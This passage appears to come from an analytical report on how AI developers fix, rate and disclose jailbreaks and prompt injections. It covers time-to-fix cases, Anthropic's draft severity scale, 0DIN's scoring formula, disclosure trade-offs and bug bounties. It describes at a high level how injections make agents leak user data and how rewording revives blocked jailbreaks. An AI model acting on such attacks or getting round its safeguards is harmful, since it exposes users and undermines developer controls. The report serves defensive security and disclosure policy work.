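Google had a similar experience on a larger scale. SecurityWeek reports that when attackers adapted their injections to the defences of Gemini 2.0, their success rate rose in 16 of 24 cases. Attackers learn about a defence from failed attempts, so a fixed defence gets weaker as people probe it. In response, Google continually ran automated attacks on Gemini 2.5 and trained it on the injections that worked. Google DeepMind (2025) explains that searching for such weaknesses by hand is too slow when the models change so quickly.

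These objections support narrow initial fixes more than slow ones. A developer can block the known wording the same day with little disruption to users, which stops most people who only copied the attack. The developer can then take a few weeks to train and test a broader fix. Google's system works this way, with configuration changes for immediate threats and retraining afterwards. This approach fails if the developer never follows the quick block with a broader fix.

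### What software research found about timing

Publishing a flaw seems to make software vendors patch it faster. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and two colleagues estimated that disclosure made a vendor about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

Patches can also attract attacks. Nandkumar, Arora and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, found that flaws that were public and patched drew more attacks on average than flaws that were secret or unpatched. When a vendor patched a previously unknown flaw, attacks rose sharply and then declined, probably because a patch shows attackers where the flaw is before many users have installed it.

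A later analysis of 473 flaws that criminals had exploited, by the security company Kenna Security and the research firm Cyentia Institute, is less favourable to early publication. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports that releasing exploit code before a patch existed created no sense of urgency among companies and gave criminals a head start. This doesn't directly contradict the 2010 estimate, which concerned vendors writing patches after a flaw was disclosed, because publishing a working exploit goes further than describing a flaw. The sample contains only exploited flaws, so it leaves out any case in which early publication led to a fix before criminals took an interest.

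The rush of attacks that follows a software patch should be much smaller for a hosted AI model, because its users have nothing to install. By the time attackers learn of the fix, the attack no longer works on that model. But if the same attack works on other companies' models, news of the fix can lead attackers to those models, just as a software patch can lead them to systems that haven't been updated.

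### Which times-to-fix are public

Only a few cases have published dates, and the best of these concern OpenAI.

| Case | What is known about the timing | Type of fix |
|---|---|---|
| Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, found by CAISI in 2025 | Fixed within one business day of the report | Not stated |
| Flaw in ChatGPT's agent mode, found by Aurascape in 2025 | Reported August 4, confirmed the same day, fixed within two weeks | Not stated |
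| Fable 5 technique, found by Amazon in 2026 | 18 days from the suspension to the announcement of a fix | New classifier |
| Lockdown Mode bypass, found by Check Point in 2026 | Fixed by September 18, published November 5 | Code change |
| Injections found by OpenAI's own attacker in 2025 | Update announced December 22, with no date of discovery | Retrained model and other safeguards |

The one-day fix doesn't show that OpenAI made the model harder to hijack. CAISI's attack combined two conventional software flaws with a prompt injection, and it worked about half the time. Fixing the software flaws would have stopped the attack even if the agent remained just as easy to hijack. OpenAI doesn't say which part it fixed, but one day is much more plausible for a code fix than for retraining and testing a model.

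Access to Fable 5 ended on June 12, so nobody outside Anthropic could use the technique on it while the company built the classifier. The attack was useful for at most a few days, although the fix took longer. The Lockdown Mode flaw may instead have been useful for longer than its fix took. Duggan notes that nobody has said how long the flaw was open, and the preview had existed since February, so an attacker could conceivably have had seven months to use it.

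Published fix times probably make developers look faster than they are. Companies have little reason to advertise a slow response, and the two-week figure comes from a press release by Aurascape, a security company promoting its own product. Some people who reported the seven-month-old Reddit jailbreak described earlier never received a reply, and cases like that have no fix time to publish.

The biggest gap in the published information is how long retraining takes. Neither OpenAI, writing about Atlas, nor Google, writing about Workspace, says how long it took to get a retrained model to users after a new attack. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed their severity, but it sets no deadline for a full fix. Developers also don't say how many reported attacks still work. Without that number, a typical time-to-fix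 can't be calculated, because the average would leave out attacks that were never fixed.

### Why the slowest developer matters

An attack that works on several companies' models stays useful until the last company fixes it. Suppose a template works on five models, each from a different developer, and each developer independently has an even chance of fixing it within two weeks. The chance that all five do so is only about 3%, so the attacker almost always has at least one vulnerable model left, even though each company can reasonably say that it responds fairly quickly.

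This matters most for jailbreaks, because the attacker chooses the model. If one developer blocks a jailbreak, its user can take the same request to another company's model and lose only the difference in quality. A developer's slowness is therefore a bigger problem when its model is strong. If a model's weights are public, people can keep using the vulnerable version after the developer releases a better one, so the attack may never stop working on that version.

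In a prompt injection attack, the victim has chosen the model, so an injection left on a web page keeps working only against visiting agents whose models haven't been fixed. Each fix makes the attack less profitable, and it may stop being worthwhile before the slowest developer acts, particularly if the biggest product is fixed first. For an attacker who wants to rob one company's customers, all that matters is how quickly that company's model supplier responds.

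A developer can do little to speed up its competitors' fixes except warn them. The first company to learn of an attack often can't tell whether it works elsewhere without trying it on other companies' products, but attacks that beat a robust model usually work on weaker ones. If the company fixes its own model and says nothing, its customers are safer, but other developers may not learn of the attack until someone uses it against them.

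## Rating the severity of a jailbreak

A developer that receives several jailbreak reports has to decide which to fix first, and a government that hears about one has to decide whether to step in. Developers and governments had no agreed way to make these decisions in June 2026, when a single report led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5 for nearly three weeks. Anthropic then drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks. The scale accounts for reuse across tasks and for publication, but not for how many developers' models a jailbreak works on. It is also a poor guide to the severity of attacks on an agent's own user.

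### The dispute over Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to anyone. Mythos 5 had fewer, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Within days, researchers at Amazon reported a technique for finding vulnerabilities, and Anthropic later trained a new classifier in response.

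The US government learned of Amazon's report and applied export controls to both models on June 12. The order restricted access by foreign nationals, even those inside the United States, and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. On June 26, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

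Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says the government was concerned about national security, because if people can jailbreak a leading model into helping with cyberattacks, that help may end up in the wrong hands. This is a commentator's summary, not the government's own explanation, but the concern was reasonable given how Anthropic had built the product. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using the same abilities, so any way around them deserved attention.

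Anthropic replied that Amazon's technique came nowhere near unlocking those abilities. It cited its own tests, in which weaker models matched Fable 5's results, including some from other developers, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7. The company concluded that the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work inside the safety margin. Katie Moussouris, a vulnerability disclosure specialist who had reviewed parts of Amazon's report, took a similar view on a podcast, according to Resilient Cyber.

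Anthropic tested only the results in Amazon's report, so its tests reveal little about what the same technique could have produced against harder targets. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos 5, but doesn't describe any attempt to push it further. On June 12, the government had to consider what else the technique might be used to do, in addition to the results it had already produced.

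It is also unclear what persuaded the government to lift the controls. In its announcement, Anthropic described its tests of weaker models and a new classifier that blocks the reported technique. It also promised to give government testers earlier access to some future models and to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks. Any of these could have been the reason.

### Five levels and four axes

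Severity matters because developers don't expect to eliminate jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber reports that Apostol Vassilev of NIST published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of safeguards can stop every adversarial prompt. The proof doesn't show how hard the prompts that get through are to find or how much damage they can do. A developer needs to know both to decide what to fix first.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates flaws in ordinary software from 0 to 10. Anthropic cited it as a precedent when it outlined its own scale for jailbreaks on June 30, and published a fuller draft in July. The company is working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and describes the draft as early.

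The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, numbered from CJS-0 to CJS-4. The bottom level is merely informational, and the four above it run from low through medium and high to critical. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If the factor were five, for example, a critical jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a low one. The scale covers only cybersecurity, so it doesn't apply to a jailbreak that gets a model to help with a biological weapon.

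An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | One vulnerability | Many different ones |
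| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization involve different kinds of expertise, which are easy to confuse. Capability gain depends on whether the model's output would help a professional hacker or only a beginner. Ease of weaponization depends on how much skill with language models the jailbreak requires. A jailbreak could take great skill to carry out but produce output that would help only a beginner, or take little skill and produce output that would help a professional.

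Unreliable output lowers the capability gain because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the useful answers. In Carlini and colleagues' test on browser extensions, for example, a beginner couldn't easily have told the real flaws from the false alarms.

The assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines the initial level. But if the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or public it is.

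Adding the scores makes sense if they behave roughly like logarithms. The harm a jailbreak does is something like the harm from each use multiplied by the number of uses, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. Anthropic calls the levels "logarithmic in spirit", although it doesn't make this argument explicitly. This argument would explain why zero gain needs a special rule. If each use does no harm, the total harm is zero however many uses there are, but adding a score of zero doesn't cancel the other three scores.

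The initial level is also a floor. An assessor can raise it if the scores seem to understate the risk, but can't lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

- The jailbreak produced something dangerous enough to matter by itself, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.
- The developer has no fix in sight.
- The jailbreak becomes materially more dangerous in combination with other unresolved findings.

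Jailbreaks with the same severity level can pose quite different threats. Suppose one jailbreak scores 4 for capability gain, 0 for breadth and 1 on each of the other axes, while another scores 1, 2, 1 and 2. Both total 6 and get the same initial level. The first gives expert-level help with one thing and is hard to obtain, which might interest an intelligence agency. The second gives modest help with many things and is fairly easy to find, so it is more likely to attract ordinary criminals. A developer would respond to them differently and would need all four scores to tell them apart.

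### Log4Shell then and now

A jailbreak's rating can change even if the model's behavior stays the same. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging program that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. The flaw became public in December 2021.

In two of Anthropic's three hypothetical cases, somebody jailbreaks a model in December 2021 and gets it to find the Log4Shell flaw. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found it at the time, so the capability gain is large and the rating is high. In the third case, somebody does the same with a model today. Every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

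A jailbreak's CJS rating can fall over time because it describes what the jailbreak adds to the tools attackers already have, and those tools improve every year. Log4Shell's CVSS base score, by contrast, has stayed at 10 out of 10 since 2021 because it describes what an attacker can do to a server that still has the flaw.

This makes the CJS scale more useful for deciding whether to withdraw a model. If a dozen other models will do the same thing, withdrawing one protects hardly anybody. By this reasoning, the technique in Amazon's report would probably have scored at or near zero for capability gain. If both sides had already accepted the scale, the first step on June 12 might have been to run the same requests through weaker models, which is much less disruptive than a worldwide suspension.

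But if severity is measured against existing tools, a developer could leave a jailbreak unfixed for a year or so and its rating would fall to zero as open models caught up with closed ones. The harm might not have fallen at all, because criminals would then have two ways of getting the same help instead of one. Developers could also use each other's leaks as an excuse, because once one of them has released a dangerous ability, any other developer's leak of the same ability is rated zero.

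A rating needs a date and a list of the tools the assessor compared. Without these, nobody can check it or tell when it is out of date.

### What happens when people reuse or share a jailbreak

An attack template that works across many hacking tasks should score high on two of the axes, breadth and ease of weaponization. Its slots give it breadth, and it is easy to weaponize if filling them in takes little skill. A one-off jailbreak for a single vulnerability scores zero for breadth. Anthropic explains that a technique that generalises lets an attacker hit many targets or repeat an attack at scale. Such a technique is also more likely to cover every step of a multi-step attack.

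Publishing a jailbreak can raise its discoverability score. A jailbreak that only a trusted reporter knows scores zero, but it gets the full score if somebody posts it on an open forum. The score rises because far more people can use the technique, even though the model hasn't changed. A jailbreak that many people could easily find by themselves scores as high as a published one.

The four axes are less suited to rating jailbreaks that criminals sell. A technique could score low for discoverability because the seller of a jailbroken service keeps it secret, even while hundreds of customers use it every day. An assessor could raise the final level to reflect this, but the axes don't require it.

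Anthropic's definition of breadth covers tasks, types of attack and "targets", meaning the things an attacker wants to break into. It does not cover how many developers' models a jailbreak works on. Anthropic's use of "universal" likewise refers to tasks. A jailbreak that works on five companies' models therefore gets the same breadth score as one that works only on Claude, although the attacker can keep using it until the last of the five companies fixes it.

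A template that works on more models could even get a lower rating. Anthropic measures capability gain against what attackers can already do with other tools, including other AI models, but doesn't specify whether this includes models that attackers have to jailbreak first. If those models count, a template that gets the same dangerous answer from five equally capable models would add little capability on any one of them, because the attacker could get the answer from the other four. Each company could then give the template a low rating, even though it is worse for everyone than one that works on a single model. The simplest fix would be to exclude models that the same jailbreak unlocks from the comparison.

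### 0DIN's score

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, runs a bug bounty programme for AI models called 0DIN, which does count the companies affected. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* sets out a formula that gives each jailbreak a score from 0 to 10:

Score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV is the share of tested vendors whose models the jailbreak works on, and BM is the share of tested models it works on. RT (retargetability) is the share of tested subjects it can be adapted to. FD (fidelity) measures how good the harmful answers are. All four run from 0 to 1.

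In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak works on three of five vendors and seven of ten models, can be adapted to two of three subjects, and has an average fidelity of 80%. It scores 6.95. The formula gives vendors more weight than models because getting past several companies' safeguards is more serious than getting past several versions of one company's product. If a jailbreak can't be adapted to other subjects, RT is zero.

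Some invented cases show how the parts trade off:

| Jailbreak | Vendors | Models | Subjects | Fidelity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works on one company's model, any subject | 1 of 5 | 1 of 10 | All | 80% | 6.05 |
| Works everywhere, but can't be adapted | 5 of 5 | 10 of 10 | One | 80% | 6.4 |
| Works everywhere on any subject | 5 of 5 | 10 of 10 | All | 80% | 9.4 |
| Works everywhere on any subject, with poor answers | 5 of 5 | 10 of 10 | All | 20% | 7.6 |

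Reuse across models makes up 40% of the total score, and reuse across tasks makes up 30%. An attack template that can be reused in both ways scores about three points higher than one that can be reused in only one. This weighting is a fairly good match for what makes a template valuable to an attacker.

The last row is less convincing because a jailbreak that produces mostly useless answers on every model outranks one that produces good answers on a single model, even if that model is the strongest on the market. Like Anthropic's scale, the formula adds up separate qualities, but has no rule that stops the scoring when the output is worthless. 0DIN's thresholds for counting a model as affected may screen out the worst cases.

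The formula also ignores what attackers can get elsewhere. Finding that a jailbreak works on more companies' models raises its 0DIN score but can lower its rating under Anthropic's draft CJS scale. 0DIN's score is better for ranking techniques and rewarding the people who find them, because it measures how much of the industry a technique affects. The CJS scale is better for judging how much more dangerous a jailbreak makes a particular model.

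0DIN gives a jailbreak the same score whether it is secret or published and used by thousands of people, so someone deciding what to fix this week would need more information than the score.

### When the victim is the agent's user

Both scales cover misuse, in which the user is the attacker. Prompt injection flaws in products usually get CVSS ratings instead. The best-known example is CVE-2025-32711, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in June 2025. Researchers at Aim Security found that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant leak its user's private data to an attacker without the user clicking anything. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and fixed it on its own servers.

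An attack like this scores high on CVSS because it works over the internet, needs no password and exposes confidential data. None of that counts on the CJS scale. The assistant only read some documents and sent their contents to the attacker, which took no hacking expertise. If the scale is taken literally, the capability gain would probably be zero, so an attack that Microsoft considered critical would be rated CJS-0. The copied "Summarize with AI" buttons would presumably get the same rating, even though they could bias the advice that a stranger's assistant gives about health or money.

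Anthropic's draft doesn't claim to cover prompt injection, so that isn't a mistake. Anthropic also puts fraud and scams outside the scope of its cybersecurity classifiers unless they involve malware or other hacking. But people may take a low CJS level to mean that an attack is harmless in general. This would be an easy error to make when an injection contains jailbreak wording, because the same text could be unimportant as a jailbreak but disastrous for the user of an email agent.

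When the user is the victim, the damage depends mostly on what the agent can reach and do. Resilient Cyber argues the same about jailbreaks in general, since the severity of a technique is very different in a customer-service chatbot than in a model that controls a company's production systems. It recommends that any severity framework eventually account for the agent's access, the actions it can take by itself and the data it can read.

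A rating for prompt injections would also have to account for whether the user would notice the attack and how easily an attacker could repeat it. The contests described earlier suggest that an attack is easier to repeat when the injected text reliably reaches the agent and the attacker doesn't need facts about the victim.

CVSS doesn't deal with these questions well either, because it was designed for software that behaves predictably. An assessor rates an attack's complexity as low or high, and neither fits an injection that works once in 200 attempts well. A company might consider that too unreliable to worry about, but at that rate an attacker who sends it to a million assistants would succeed about 5,000 times. A CVSS rating also applies to a flaw in a particular product. If the same injected text works on a rival's assistant, the rival has to rate its own flaw separately, and neither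 rating reflects that attackers can reuse the template.

| What changes | CJS draft | 0DIN's score | CVSS base score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack works on more tasks | Rises | Rises | Little direct effect |
| It works on more developers' models | No direct effect, and may fall | Rises | No effect |
| Somebody publishes it | Rises | No effect | No effect |
| Other tools can do the same | Falls | No effect | No effect |
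| The agent can reach more of its user's data | No effect | No effect | May rise |

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards, is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System that may fill some of the gap. The system has reached version 0.8 and initially focuses on the security risks of agents. Besides jailbreaks, it covers poisoned training data and agents that pursue the wrong goals.

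### Who decides the score

The most obvious criticism of Anthropic's scale is that AI developers drafted it and will use it to grade flaws in their own products. Resilient Cyber compares this to software vendors that maintain their own vulnerability ratings, and expects the same doubts about credibility. It would prefer that an outside body such as OWASP take over the scale. Its author, a founding member of OWASP's scoring project, admits to being biased. That project's founding members also include people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so moving the scale there would reduce the developers' influence but not remove it.

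Outside testers already disagree with developers about severity. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes the experience of FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of the leading developers before release and is led by Adam Gleave, who co-wrote the article. Developers listen to FAR.AI's findings, but they dispute their severity, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act at all. FAR.AI has better contacts than almost any independent researcher, so others probably fare worse.

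An agreed scale would help with the first of these problems, because the two sides could argue about a particular axis instead of a general impression. The floor in Anthropic's draft stops a developer from lowering a level after scoring, but the developer could still choose low scores to begin with. Developers would be most tempted to do this on capability gain, since a zero there ends the whole assessment. Anthropic also stood to benefit most on that axis in June, when its case for Fable 5 rested on what weaker models could do.

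Such choices would be easier to challenge if a developer had to publish the comparison, naming the weaker tools and showing that they produced the same results. Other researchers could then repeat the test. Anthropic named the models it had compared with Fable 5, which is more than most developers do when they dismiss a report.

The history of CVSS also suggests that people will rely too much on severity scores. Resilient Cyber cites research in which choosing what to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. US federal agencies nevertheless set their patching deadlines mainly by CVSS scores for years. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has since replaced that approach with one that considers factors such as whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw. Another system, EPSS, estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw within 30 days. Resilient Cyber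 says organisations that use EPSS can cover the same risk with one-eighth of the work.

Developers of hosted models can measure actual use more easily than software vendors can. Once they know what a technique looks like, they can search their own records and count how often people have tried it. Anthropic's draft has no axis for actual use, although a developer could raise the final level on that basis. Adding one would be an easy improvement, but outsiders would have to trust the developer's count.

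The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, has since proposed its own rating system modelled on CVSS, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, November 10, 2026). It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of the axes in Anthropic's draft. Because the system belongs to the whole association, it should be harder for any one company to bend the rules in its favour, but the developers are still grading themselves.

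The Frontier Model Forum is well placed to count how many companies' models a jailbreak affects, which no single developer can do from its own logs. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, and its *FMF Information-Sharing* page lists jailbreaks among the examples. If each member tried a reported technique on its own models and shared the result, the group could give a higher severity rating to one that works on all of them.

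## Whether to publish, withhold or report a reusable attack

Someone who finds a reusable attack can publish it, keep it secret or report it privately to the developer. Software researchers have argued about the same choice for decades, and many settled on coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately and publishes it after a fix or an agreed delay. This works best when the flaw can be fixed and the finder knows who has to fix it. With an attack template, there may be no complete fix, and the finder may need to notify a dozen companies.

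### Does finding flaws help at all?

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla asked whether the public benefits when well-meaning researchers look for flaws in software. A researcher who reports a flaw gets it patched, but attackers also learn about the flaw from the patch and can attack everyone who hasn't installed the patch yet. If nobody else would have found the flaw, the research has caused attacks that would not otherwise have happened.

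Searching for flaws is still worthwhile if criminals would soon have found the same ones, or if each patch leaves noticeably fewer to find. Rescorla checked records of known vulnerabilities for a decline in the rate at which people find flaws in a program, and couldn't establish one. The data were consistent with a rate that stays constant for years.

Andy Ozment replied the same year with evidence from Microsoft's security bulletins that separate researchers sometimes find the same flaw. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Stuart Schechter studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers take unusual care over security. People reported flaws in its oldest code less and less often, so the supply of undiscovered flaws can shrink, at least in code that careful programmers have mostly stopped changing.

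Hosted AI models avoid much of the harm that worried Rescorla, because a developer can fix the model for all its users at once. But the supply of attacks shows little sign of running out. Participants in Gray Swan's Arena kept succeeding at a steady rate until the contest closed, which looks a lot like Rescorla's constant rate. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) cite research by one of them that combined simple public techniques. It found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, in two of four leading models.

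If 100 jailbreaks work on a model and the developer blocks one, the other 99 still work. A report is much more useful if the developer can use it to block a whole family of attacks.

Newer models resist more of the known attacks. According to 0DIN's *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, 130 jailbreaks in the bounty programme's catalogue worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The 11 is a minimum, because Anthropic suspended Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished testing. These figures show progress against attacks that somebody has already reported, but the number of undiscovered attacks could be falling much more slowly.

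### The case for publishing immediately

The argument for publishing a working attack straight away has three premises:

1. Attackers already know the attack or will soon find it.
2. Developers fix attacks only under public pressure.
3. Defenders need the details to protect themselves.

Publishing an attack gives attackers nothing new if they already have it. 0DIN's 11 working jailbreaks show that several people can have ways past a new model's safeguards by the time one makes the news. But people had submitted those jailbreaks to a bounty programme, so they don't show that criminals had them too. Few Arena participants found a widely reusable template, so attackers may collectively know plenty of jailbreaks without knowing the one somebody is about to publish.

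The number of attackers who know about a jailbreak also matters. Suppose 2,000 people would copy a jailbreak if they saw it online. Public pressure gets it fixed in 5 days, while a private report gets it fixed in 20. If the developer ignores the report, it takes the developer 60 days to notice the jailbreak on its own. The table shows the number of people who can use the jailbreak multiplied by the number of days it works. All the figures are invented.

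| Attackers who already know | Published at once | Reported, and the developer acts | Reported, and the developer ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10,100 | 400 | 1,200 |
| 500 | 12,500 | 10,000 | 30,000 |

If only 20 attackers know the jailbreak, publishing is by far the worst choice, even when the developer ignores private reports. If 500 know it, publishing is much better than being ignored, though still slightly worse than a private report that works. (The table counts every copier as equal to a skilled attacker. That overstates the harm of publishing if most copiers only want to see the model swear.)

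Barton-Cooper and Gleave offer some evidence that developers respond to pressure. Anthropic runs a secretive reporting programme for biology jailbreaks and an open one for cybersecurity jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference, because Anthropic opened the cybersecurity programme after the US government acted against Fable 5. But this pressure came from a government and, by Anthropic's account, followed a report by Amazon's researchers. 0DIN instead blames the jailbreaker Pliny's viral posts for the suspension. If Anthropic's account is right, the episode shows that pressure can work without anyone posting a template publicly.

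Publishing doesn't reliably produce a fix either. In VentureBeat's GPT-4o-era *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT*, Pliny said that, as far as Pliny knew, developers had never fully patched any of the jailbreaks, and that when people reported one had stopped working, a few retries or changed words usually revived it. Pliny was judging Pliny's own work, and an attack that needs retries is less useful to someone who wants to automate it. Still, the claim fits the evidence that light rewording revives many old jailbreaks.

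How much detail defenders need depends on their role. The model's developer needs the full text of the attack, but can get it privately. A company that builds an agent on somebody else's model can restrict the agent's tools if it knows what kind of action the attack causes, and the agent's users can turn off a risky feature. Neither needs a working copy of the attack, so defenders' need for details is a stronger reason for a quick public warning than for publishing the template.

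Anthropic endorses the security community's view that defenders gain more than attackers from responsible disclosure of software flaws. That view depends on defenders being able to act on what they learn, but users of a hosted model can't retrain it.

Independent researchers need the attack's text to check whether a fix works. That is a good reason to publish it eventually, or at least to give it to testers the developer doesn't control, but it doesn't justify publishing before the developer has tried to fix the problem.

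### The case for keeping it secret

One argument against publishing is that these attacks are hard to fix. When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, it wrote that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is probably impossible. If there is never a complete fix, there may never be a safe time to publish. A published template is also free to copy, and one that works on several developers' models exposes all of them at once.

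Publishing a single example can also reveal the whole family of attacks, because someone who doesn't understand the example can ask a model for variations, much as GPT-5.4 wrote new attacks from those in the LLMail-Inject contest.

Defenders can also learn from one example, as Peng and colleagues showed with their classifier. A developer that gets the example a few weeks before everyone else can train and test a defence before the copying starts. If everyone gets it on the same day, others can paste the attack and use it before that defence is ready.

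Keeping an attack secret from the developer as well as the public does nothing to stop people who already have it, and the finder usually can't tell how many there are. Complete secrecy makes sense only if the developer could do nothing with the information, which is rarely true of a hosted model.

Publishing a jailbreak for an open-weight model adds fairly little harm when attackers can train the safeguards away themselves, even though nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded. Publishing a prompt injection is worse, because its victims are people who run the model for honest purposes. But those people also most need to hear that the weakness exists, because they can switch models or limit their agents' access.

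Secrecy also leaves outsiders dependent on the developer's word. If nobody else has the attack, nobody else can tell whether the fix works.

### The case for a limited delay

Coordinated disclosure is meant to give the developer time to fix a flaw, and a deadline for doing so, before the finder publishes it. The finder must be free to publish when the deadline passes, because a developer has less reason to hurry if it knows the finding will stay secret. The delay also has to be short enough that few other attackers find the same flaw in the meantime. In studies of ordinary software, others found between about 6% and 13% of flaws within a year or before a patch, which makes a delay of a month or two look fairly safe, but nobody has a comparable figure for attack templates.

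Under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* policy, Anthropic aims to share details of the flaws it finds in other people's software after 30 days if they are serious and 45 days if not, although a patch or a compelling security reason can change the date. Its programme for biology jailbreaks of its own models sets no date for disclosure, and participants need permission to reveal even jailbreaks that Anthropic has already fixed.

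It is reasonable to disclose less about jailbreaks than about software flaws. Correcting the code closes a software flaw, but a jailbreak that a classifier now blocks may work again after some rewording. In biology, a single successful jailbreak could also do far more harm. These reasons only justify keeping the jailbreak's text secret. Telling the public that somebody found a universal jailbreak in March and that it stopped working in May would help attackers very little.

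The finder and the developer also have to agree on what counts as fixed. If the original attack text fails 300 times in a row, its true success rate is probably below 1%. That test is easy to run but covers only one wording, so the fix should also have to block a set of variations that the developer hasn't trained on. Without an agreed test, the developer can keep delaying publication by saying the fix is incomplete, or the finder can publish as soon as one filter blocks the original text.

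A template that works on several companies' models makes the deadline much harder to set. If the finder publishes when the first company is ready, the other companies' models are still vulnerable. In the invented example with 20 attackers, publishing 40 days before the slowest developer's fix would give 2,020 people 40 days to use the template on that developer's model, or 80,800 in the table's units. But if the finder waits for every company, the slowest one decides when the public finds out. The least bad option is probably to tell every developer about a fixed deadline on the same day, and to withhold the template's exact wording if any of them misses it.

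### Where a finder can report an attack

In August 2024, Axios reported in *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) that no technology company had a formal process for paying outside researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's output. That month, Anthropic's *Model safety bug bounty* offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Anthropic raised the maximum to $25,000 in 2025, in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, and has since raised it to $35,000. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made its biology bounty a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000.

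| Channel | What it accepts | Who can use it | Top payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Bio Bounty Program | Universal jailbreaks for biology | Accepted applicants | $50,000 |
| Anthropic's Model Safety Bug Bounty Program | Universal jailbreaks for biology | Accepted applicants | $35,000 |
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Prompt injection and other flaws that cause real harm | Anyone | $7,500 |
| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme | Cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | Nothing |

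Both biology programmes use "universal" to mean that an attack works across many questions on one developer's model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which preceded the current one, required a single prompt to get answers to all five test questions in a fresh conversation without triggering moderation. Only the first person to do this would get the full $25,000. Someone who spent a month on the problem and finished second could get only a smaller award, at OpenAI's discretion.

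Most people who try for these rewards earn nothing. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes an open contest in which 339 participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. Four teams shared $55,000, or about $160 per participant and less than 20 cents per exchange. Only one of the four passed every level with a single universal jailbreak, though another came close.

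Barton-Cooper and Gleave report Anthropic's argument that a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on a black market if there are no well-paid legitimate channels. There is little evidence that anyone buys jailbreak templates, so public attention may compete more strongly with those channels than black-market buyers do. When OpenAI released its GPT-OSS models in August 2025, it also opened a $500,000 contest for finding new risks in them. But Pliny posted a jailbreak on X, according to Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025).

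OpenAI's public programme is the main paid route for reporting prompt injections against its agents. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* puts the top reward at $7,500, for serious problems that researchers can reproduce consistently. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* rules exclude jailbreaks that only produce rude language or easily searchable information. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* reports that staff from either the safety or the security programme may handle a submission, which means the finder doesn't have to classify it correctly.

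OpenAI expects attacks on agents reported to its safety bug bounty to work about half the time, according to Particle News' *OpenAI launches safety bug bounty to catch AI abuse*. This threshold makes sense because staff have to reproduce each report. But an injection that works once in 200 attempts falls far short of it and can still be profitable. OpenAI could accept reports of such attacks if the finder documented, say, ten successes in 2,000 attempts.

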